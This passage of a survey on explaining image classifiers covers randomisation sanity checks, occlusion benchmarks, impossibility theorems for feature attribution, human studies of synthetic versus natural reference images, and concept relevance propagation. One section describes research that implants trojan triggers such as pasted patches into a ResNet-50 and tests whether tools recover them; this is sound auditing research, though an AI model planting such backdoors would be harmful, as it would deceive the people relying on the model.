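One of several reasons Binder and colleagues give for the mismatch is that the test favours noise. SSIM depends on how two patches vary together, so two unrelated patterns of random dots score near zero. A method that printed new random dots each time would do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient heatmaps pass. The same reasoning may explain why Grad-CAM's smooth maps kept a high SSIM.

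Heatmaps from before and after randomisation should also partly agree because irrelevant features should stay irrelevant. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of water behind a fish, no set of weights above them, learned or random, can make the output respond to it. A faithful map therefore leaves the water blank both times. The two maps could differ there only if the method assigned relevance where there is none.

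Randomisation also changes the network less than one might expect. In ResNets, residual connections let activations bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. In networks without residual connections, strong activations tend to keep their influence. For example, every activation in one group of neurons might be at least ten times as large as any in a second group with the same number of neurons. If random weights give the first group a positive total contribution, the theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the second group's contribution has about a 3 per cent chance of being larger.

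For these reasons, the test should not be used to rank methods. A method whose explanations change more after randomisation is not necessarily more faithful, and a method may pass partly because of noise. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation changes the explanation at all.

The reply does not refute the main result of Sixt and colleagues, because that result does not depend on random weights. In the same trained network, two classes can have very different scores on the same photograph and still get nearly the same z-plus map. Unresponsive lower layers explain why both maps leave the background blank, but not why both divide the heat between a cat and a dog in the same way. Success on occlusion tests does not refute the result either, since a map that finds the only object in a photograph does well whichever class it was meant to explain.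 The LRP heatmaps that Binder and colleagues display also use mixed rules, with LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers. The z-plus rule applied throughout a deep network can therefore show which parts of the image contributed to the network's active features, but it is poor evidence for why the network chose one class over another.

### Revised randomisation tests

Other work has found that the test's outcome varies with the set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) traced some failures to the choice of task rather than to insensitivity to the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified responds to randomisation, but that the results depend on how the random weights are drawn.

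*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over repeated samples before comparing maps, so noise does less to improve a method's score. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex, or disordered, the heatmap becomes, instead of measuring similarity between maps. Both versions still test only whether the map depends on the weights, so a map could pass even if it attributes the decision to the wrong pixels.

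Papers from 2026 still use the original test, with some adjustments. Because of Binder's criticism, *Playing the Network Backward* replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of local edge directions. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* adds an input check that shuffles an image's pixels and measures how much the heatmap changes.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, ran the test on 40 images from four apple classes. It compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The rank correlations with the original maps were:

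| Randomised part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. That may be right, but SmoothGrad is also designed to remove noise, and by Binder's argument a less noisy map tends to change less when the network's weights are randomised. Smooth MPRT would be a fairer comparison.

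The method in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a network into parts with non-negative weights and applies LRP to them. It has a problem much like the one Sixt and colleagues described. Randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 produced a change that only one of three similarity measures detected. The paper attributes this to the non-negative matrices, though it describes the mechanism as a signal that grows too large for the last layers to matter.

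### Occlusion as the standard

Changing the image instead of the network keeps the trained model intact. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps of 2,510 PASCAL VOC photographs as the reference for faithfulness. They calculated the rank correlation between these maps and each method's heatmaps:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
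| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Class activation mapping (CAM) | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. But all five methods agree only weakly with occlusion, and Grad-CAM's lead over c-MWP is small compared with how far both are from matching it well.

The reference also has faults. A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the drop in score may partly reflect the network's reaction to the square. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of heatmap methods, attributes this failure to asking a method to extrapolate beyond realistic inputs. Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that occurs twice. If either of two wheels is enough to identify a car, covering one changes the score little,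 so both appear unimportant. The result also depends on what replaces the covered pixels, as it did with the earlier example network. Binder and colleagues concede that unrealistic images and arbitrary replacements are weaknesses of their own occlusion test.

One remedy, called ROAR, is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and retrain the network, so that altered images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Sixt and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients do worse on this test than randomly chosen pixels. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use evidence the original didn't need. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the removed pixels held, and only indirectly whether the original network relied on them.

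How well a method scores can depend heavily on the test. Guided backpropagation, for example, beats the gradient when Binder and colleagues blur the top patches, comes last of five methods in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, and does worse than chance under ROAR. The photographs may account for part of the difference, since a map that highlights every object scores worse on PASCAL VOC's mixed scenes.

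### What no heatmap can guarantee

Even a correctly computed heatmap may not answer the viewer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

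Two models can have the same heatmap but respond in opposite ways to the same change in a pixel. Suppose the input is a single pixel with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. As the pixel brightens from 0 to 1, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, but brightening the pixel a little more raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, always allow such pairs. Without further assumptions, a user who sees only the heatmap cannot be sure of predicting better than chance how the output responds to a change in a feature.

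The plain gradient does answer this question for small enough changes. The theorem does not directly cover Grad-CAM or excitation backprop, because their values don't add up to a difference from a baseline. LRP's conservation rule resembles completeness, but an LRP heatmap depends on how the layers are arranged as well as on the function they compute, so the theorem does not automatically apply to LRP either.

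Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three sets of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the heatmap value predicted the direction of the effect or whether the effect would be unusually large. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data with few features, the gradient and similar local methods sometimes did much better. People don't usually read a photograph's heatmap one pixel at a time, so the image results are weaker evidence against maps of whole regions.

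In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other inputs more than the prediction alone does. A gradient is not informative for differentiable functions in general, because a function with a given value and slope at one point can do almost anything elsewhere. It becomes informative if the user knows that the function's slope and curvature are small everywhere. The proofs concern tabular data and extend to any finite number of explanations. Geirhos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about synthesised images.

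Heatmaps face another limit when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different members of a correlated pair. A faithful ranking would order the pair differently for each network, so a stable ranking must either misrepresent one network or leave the pair unranked. The proof is a four-line contradiction, verified by the proof checker Lean. The result matters most to someone who wants a heatmap to show which features predict the class in general. It matters less to someone inspecting one fixed network, whose heatmap need not agree with another network's.

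Scoring groups of features can avoid some of these problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that group scores can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, suppose a watermark covers ten pixels and a classifier's output cannot change faster than its input. To test whether the classifier responds to the watermark, one can run it on copies of the image with small random changes to those pixels. This test never reports a response that doesn't exist. If each pixel changes by up to 5 per cent, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1 per cent at least nine times out of ten.

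## What people learn from synthetic images, real examples and heatmaps

An explanation can match what the network computes and still be of little use to the person looking at it. Researchers measure usefulness by showing people explanations and then giving them a task with a known answer, such as predicting how a unit will respond to a new image or looking for a fault the researchers built into the network.

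### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people can predict the responses of feature maps in Inception-V1. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one feature map and nine that activated it least. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the feature map's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet.

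Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right in 82 per cent of trials (plus or minus 4) with synthetic references and 92 per cent (plus or minus 2) with photographs. People who saw no references did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With photographs, participants were also more confident, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

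A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number and kind of reference images. With all 18 references, participants scored 91 per cent using photographs and 72 per cent using synthetic images. With a single strongly activating image, the format many papers use to present a unit, they scored 73 and about 65 per cent. Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who did not. In the first experiment, feature maps chosen because they looked easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

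One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic images had considered it a strength that these images aren't limited to natural ones, because this was supposed to show more precisely what a unit detects. The reply is a good answer for understanding how a network behaves on ordinary photographs, but synthetic images may still be more useful for inputs unlike any photograph in the dataset.

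The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two test photographs from opposite extremes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated it on two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the new photographs probably excited the units, but not for an entirely different reason. People had learned what a unit's strongest inputs look like, but not much about its other responses. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly proved that a function's extremes guarantee little about its values in between.

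### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Synthesis was appealing partly because it should separate what drives a response from what appears alongside it in photographs, as a dog's face appears alongside its eye. If it does, people who see synthetic images should be better at predicting how the response changes when part of a photograph is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again on Inception-V1. They started with a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought had the higher activation. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers, and the paper's two first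 authors also answered every trial as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference helped the crowd workers about equally, and none helped much. Even without references, people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, and workers with references did only about four percentage points better.

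These results don't support the claim that synthetic images are better at separating causes from the features that usually appear with them. But Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the square's fixed size and shape limit the precision of their test. If the square covers both the eye and most of the face, the trial can't show whether a participant knew which one mattered. They also ran the 2020 choice task online, and participants again did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

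### Do better synthetic images help?

All these experiments used the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or close variants of it, so newer synthesis methods might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the occlusion task with 174 participants, using images of output-layer units made with MACO, a method from 2023. Both the kind of visualisation and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. However, one condition showed no visualisation, so this overall effect does not by itself show that one synthesis method beats another. Output units also stand for whole classes, which are probably easier to recognise than the features of a hidden channel.

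Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate images from their own method, VITAL, and from other synthesis methods. Participants rated how well images generated for a class matched the class name, and how well images generated for a unit inside the network matched photographs that strongly activated that unit. VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods. In a harder task, participants described an image generated for a class without being told the class name, and a language model measured how similar their description was to that name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

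The free descriptions are the strongest evidence because they show that people could recognise the class without a hint. The comparison with photographs favours VITAL, since the method constructs images whose activations resemble those of strongly activating image patches. Recognising a class is different from predicting a unit's response. From a clear picture of a zebra, people can tell which class a unit stands for, but they may still not know whether the unit would respond to a striped sofa.

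### Larger and newer networks

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have enough units to represent each feature separately. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with the choice task on nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

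Neither more parameters nor more training data made the models easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent on all the models, and slightly lower on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every model. They helped much more even for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, although synthetic images worked better for that network than for the ordinary version. This improvement fits the idea that such training removes some of the noise from activation maximisation.

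A later experiment gives reason to doubt small differences between models in this task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what activates it most. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, presumably because the weakly activating references let them rule out one of the answers. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, so the transformer was further above its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

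This flaw matters less for the comparison between photographs and synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues included conditions with no weakly activating references, where elimination is harder, and photographs still outperformed synthetic images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice task with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw a feature's synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, each with a heatmap showing where it responded. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They used features from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

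The researchers compared two transformers trained on labelled photographs with four foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on much broader collections of images. On the clicking task, 50 means clicking where the heat is average and 100 means finding the hottest point. The scores were:

| Model | Training | Clicking score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 |
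| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size, and there was also less agreement between people's descriptions of their features. People's confidence did not reliably indicate how well they understood the features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that model came last on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions.

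Models whose features responded in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between this property and the clicking score. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable pattern like this among individual units. The studies may disagree because one compares units and the other compares model averages. The task probably matters too, since a compact feature is easier to click on than one spread over the whole scene. Colin and colleagues also report no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy. They measured a correlation of −0.48 between clicking score and ImageNet accuracy, but with only six models, even a fairly strong correlation would not reach significance.

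Participants in this study saw all three kinds of explanation together, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

### Faults that the data do not show

So far, photographs have been at least as helpful as synthetic images. The main argument for synthesis is for a different task, finding faults nobody has seen yet. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that a dataset-based method can describe a network's behaviour only for features in the dataset. If something else triggers a failure, no heatmap of the available images will show it. Activation maximisation is not limited to those images, so in principle it can construct the trigger.

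The example network illustrates both the argument and its weak point. Suppose training has left it with an extra unit that computes ReLU(x₄ − 5), where x₄ is the fourth pixel, and adds 20 times the result to the class score. This unit outputs zero for every image whose fourth pixel is below 5, so the score and the heatmaps from the gradient, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and excitation backprop are the same as before. The usual image, (3, 1, 1, 2), still scores 8. The fault is easy to see once someone has an image such as (3, 1, 1, 6), for which the score is 24 and the derivative for the fourth pixel is 19 instead of −1.

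The best input contains the trigger, so activation maximisation can find this unit without such an image, but only if the search starts in the right place. With the same penalty as before, a search from (1, 1, 1, 1) still ends at (2, 1, 2, 1), because the extra unit is inactive throughout and contributes nothing to the gradient. A search from (1, 1, 1, 6) ends at (2, 1, 3, 19), with a score of 275.

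The well-known successes of heatmaps fit this argument. The horse photographs that researchers examined included the copyright tag, and the photographs of doctors and nurses included their faces. Casper and colleagues also question how much a heatmap adds in such cases, since someone who already has images that cause the failure can study the network's answers to them directly. That objection seems too strong for the horse photographs, because the classifier labelled them correctly and its answers alone could not have revealed the problem.

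### Searching for implanted triggers

To test the argument, Casper and colleagues built faults into a network on purpose. They continued training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a small number of altered examples, so that it learned to associate a trigger with a wrong class. Such implanted faults are called trojans. There were 12, four of each kind:

- **Patches.** A small picture pasted anywhere in the image changes the answer. A smiley face turns any image into a "bullfrog", and a strawberry turns a red wolf into a "goose".
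- **Styles.** Redrawing the whole image in a certain texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, changes the answer.
- **Natural features.** An ordinary object in the scene changes the answer. A fork, for example, leads to "cicada".

The patches worked on 92 to 98 per cent of test images, the styles on 82 to 100 per cent, and the natural features on only 31 to 43 per cent. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

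The researchers first tested heatmaps under the best possible conditions, using images that already contained a patch trigger. They ran 16 methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Grad-CAM, on 100 such images with both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured the correlation between each heatmap and the area of the patch. Most methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently.

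Correlation with the whole patch is a strict test. The patch covers about 8 per cent of the image. A heatmap that marked a quarter of the patch and nothing else, such as the eyes and mouth of the smiley face, would have a correlation of only about 0.48, although a person would see at once where to look. The test also favours occlusion, because its covering square marks solid areas. Failing to beat an edge detector is still a bad sign, because the edge detector is scored the same way.

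In the test of synthesis tools, people had to identify each trojan's trigger without seeing any image that contained it. Casper and colleagues ran nine tools on each trojan and showed the ten best results from each tool to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the results of all nine tools together. Random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time.

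No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. Activation maximisation showed no convincing sign of success when the search adjusted the image's Fourier components, as Olah and colleagues recommend. But when a small network generated the image and the search adjusted that network, maximising the target class was among the best methods. Maximising hidden units connected to the class worked less well than maximising the class score itself. None of the tools could recover the style triggers. People scored highest when they saw all the results together, but not by a significant margin.

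The other leading tools came from research on attacking networks. They optimise a patch so that pasting it into various photographs makes the network classify them as the target class. These tools need real photographs as backgrounds, so they are not network-centric in the sense of Yosinski and colleagues. But the photographs don't have to contain the trigger, and the argument about unseen faults depends on that.

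One of the tools, SNAFUE, then searches a large collection of real image patches for those that the network represents most like the synthetic ones, and keeps the patches that fool it best. When the researchers ran it on another classifier, ResNet-18, they found that pasting a cat onto an envelope could make the network classify the image as a carton. Nobody had implanted this fault. The cat picture came from an existing collection, but its combination with an envelope was new, and a heatmap of either picture alone would not have shown the problem.

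Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more with less information, because they found some triggers without examples, while heatmaps struggled even with examples. The comparison is indirect, since people judged the synthetic images while a formula scored the heatmaps. People who saw several images of different animals, all labelled "bullfrog" and all with a smiley face, could probably name the trigger without any explanation. The benchmark is also easier than real debugging. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and a real auditor has no list of eight options that includes the answer.

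### Heatmaps and unknown cues

The benchmark used triggers that cause wrong answers. A network can also rely on an irrelevant cue that happens to give right answers in the data, as the horse classifier did. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied whether explanations reveal such a cue to someone who does not know to look for it.

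The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had put in other classes. The network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images moved into the class with the cue. For a normal network, this share had to be below 10 per cent for every cue.

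When an image contained the tag, heatmaps from a network that relied on it did highlight it. But heatmaps from normal networks highlighted it too. The table shows how closely the heatmaps matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, measured by structural similarity (SSIM):

| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: normal network | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
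| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog classifiers, the difference is so small that a bright tag is almost no evidence of whether the network uses it. The gradient heatmap even matched the tag better when the network ignored it. Background blur was harder to detect, and no method did so reliably. Adebayo and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM or excitation backprop in this comparison, so the numbers apply to gradient-based pixel maps.

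Someone who does not suspect the tag may have only images without it, so the researchers also compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks on such images. With guided backpropagation on the hand X-rays, the heatmaps were fairly similar (0.75), so a viewer would have little reason for concern. The gradient heatmaps were less alike (0.37), but noisy gradients from two separately trained networks can differ a lot anyway, so a viewer would not know that the difference had anything to do with a tag.

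They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model themselves. Some saw only the network's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from SmoothGrad, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user specifies. For the faulty network, the median ratings were:

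| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only the TCAV group rejected the faulty network, and only when warned. TCAV can test for the tag by name, which helps only after someone has thought of the tag. Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend using heatmaps to check a suspected visible cue, by taking images that contain the cue and making heatmaps for the class it is supposed to favour. They had false alarms themselves, so it makes sense to compare the result with that from a network known to ignore the cue.

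In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) defend heatmaps by arguing that people may miss information in them. Using simple pictures of geometric shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on an artificial cue and 100 that did not. A separate classifier then learned to identify the kind of network from a single heatmap made with integrated gradients. They tested this classifier on heatmaps from networks it had not seen during training.

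On one of their two datasets, the classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time, even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. On the other dataset, its accuracy on such images was between 59 and 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People could see no obvious sign of the fault in these heatmaps.

This weakens the claim that a heatmap can expose a fault only on an input that shows it. Learning to rely on a cue seems to change how a network processes other images, and those changes can leave traces in the heatmaps for those images. But an auditor would find the traces hard to use, because the classifier learned from heatmaps of 140 networks, half of them trained with the cue it was supposed to detect. Someone who can produce such networks already knows the cue, and Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on one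 cue would recognise another.

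## Methods that combine unit visualisation with heatmaps

A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence for a class lies, but not what the network detected there. If the heatmap highlights a bird's head, the network may have used the colour of the eye, the shape of the beak or a red stripe. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail but still shows only locations. A synthetic image produced by activation maximisation suggests what a unit detects, but not whether that unit mattered for a particular photograph. Several methods try to provide both kinds of information, usually by finding the units that mattered for an input and then visualising them.

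### Concept relevance propagation

An ordinary heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) adds together the relevance that arrives through all the channels of a layer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, take this sum apart. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) has five steps:

1. Run LRP from the class score down to a chosen layer, which gives every channel a relevance.
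2. Rank the channels by relevance and pick one.
3. Set the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero.
4. Continue down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that channel alone.
5. Show real images that represent the channel, so that a viewer can work out what it detects.

The values in a channel's heatmap add up to that channel's contribution to the class score. In the example network, channel A contributes 11 and channel B contributes −3.

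These sums can show contributions that a heatmap understates. In a photograph of a dog, a "fur" channel contributed more in total than an "eye" channel. The ordinary heatmap made the eye look more important because its relevance was concentrated in a few bright pixels, while the fur's relevance was spread thinly over the body.

CRP can also trace one channel's relevance to the channels below it. For a photograph of a bee-eater, the relevance of a VGG-16 channel that seemed to detect animals on branches came from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The researchers based these descriptions on example images, so they are interpretations.

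Relevance can also be summed by image region. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* arranges relevance in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each part of the image. For the example network, the rows would be (7, 4) for channel A and (0, −3) for channel B. In photographs of animals, half of the evidence from the head passed through 24 of the 512 channels in a late layer.

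Two papers apply CRP to tasks other than photo classification. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies it to models that outline or detect objects. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. There, the map for a channel shows which bases affected the output for a cell type through that channel.

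### Choosing images by relevance

The usual way to describe a channel is to show the images that activate it most. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues propose relevance maximisation (RelMax), which selects the images in which the channel was most relevant to a class. The two methods rank images by different totals over the channel's cells i:

activation: Σᵢ aᵢ(x)  relevance: Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | class)

The rankings differ when later layers discard or reverse the channel's activity. Suppose again that the example network's class score is 2 × A − 2 × B in region 1 and that region 2 has no influence. The image (0, 0, 5, 5) activates channel A with a total of 15, compared with 11 for the usual image, (3, 1, 1, 2). But all of the first image's channel A activity is in region 2, so the channel's relevance is 0, compared with 14 for the usual image. Ranking by activation would put (0, 0, 5, 5) above the usual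 image, although channel A's activity in it doesn't affect the class score.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found something similar in a trained VGG-16 network, where several channels responded to buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

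RelMax also helped explain how a network used a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that most activated the relevant channels suggested that these channels detected white strokes. The images in which the channels were most relevant showed, more specifically, that the network used the channels to detect written characters. Switching off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark lowered the network's confidence, but it still recognised the safe, so the watermark was not decisive.

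The researchers took one of these channels and looked for other classes in which it was relevant. They found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. The same channel helped the network to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting the channel would also remove legitimate evidence. An LRP heatmap of the safe could have highlighted the watermark but could not have identified the other classes.

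Activation is measured directly, but the relevance that RelMax uses depends on the choice of LRP rules, so a poor rule can distort the choice of example images as well as the heatmap. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, add that CRP does not guarantee that relevance is comparable between layers. They define relevance on complete paths from input to output, scale it to sum to 1, and give any set of neurons the total relevance of the paths through it. In the example network, the path from the first pixel through channel A gets 6/8, and channel A as a whole gets 11/8.

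### The black border study

To test whether CRP helps people, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Crowd workers saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. There were 25 people for each of five methods. The table shows how often they were right for three of them:

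| Explanation | When the border mattered | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

LRP and SHAP did worse than Grad-CAM. CRP's advantage was large and statistically significant, but the workers knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show that CRP reveals unsuspected ones. CRP users saw both channel heatmaps and example images, and the study cannot separate their effects. They still wrongly blamed the border in about 27 per cent of cases.

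People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did little better than guessing. Those who saw CRP explanations did best but rated them the least clear.

### Starting activation maximisation from a photograph

Feature accentuation shows what a unit responds to by exaggerating it in the photograph itself. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start the search from the photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximise

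a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Here a(x) is the unit's activation and h(x) is the activity of an early layer. The weight λ controls how far the image may drift.

Montavon and colleagues had measured the distance from the photograph in pixels, and with a strong penalty their search revealed little more than a gradient heatmap. A penalty on early-layer activity discourages faint stripes more than a pixel penalty does. The stripes change each pixel only slightly, but they activate edge-detecting filters, which output zero for an even grey patch. In the experiments, the pixel penalty left faint patterns across the background, while the early-layer penalty mostly confined changes to the relevant objects.

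The method can also add features that the original photograph lacks. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, school-bus features appeared, although the photograph had strongly suppressed that class score. They therefore mask the result with a heatmap, so that the changes show only where the original photograph excited the unit. They scale the mask against heatmaps of many other photographs, because rescaling each map separately would make weak evidence look strong.

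Accentuation can make a classifier's mistakes easier to understand. One network labelled a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck.

Hamblin and colleagues also repeated the test in which Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks process synthetic images differently from photographs. Networks processed accentuated images much more like photographs than they had the earlier synthetic images. On average, the accentuated images' activations were more similar to those of photographs of the same class than the photographs' activations were to one another. This is partly by design, since each search began with a correctly classified photograph, stayed close to it in an early layer and raised its class score.

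Hamblin and colleagues' human experiment used 50 units of Inception-V1 and photographs that excited a unit but differed from its top-activating image. With or without an explanation, 298 participants chose which of two similar new images would activate the unit. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuation, 55.9 per cent with the top-activating image and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but accentuation was only 2.5 percentage points better than the top-activating image, in a test designed for cases where that image might mislead.

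### Activation atlases

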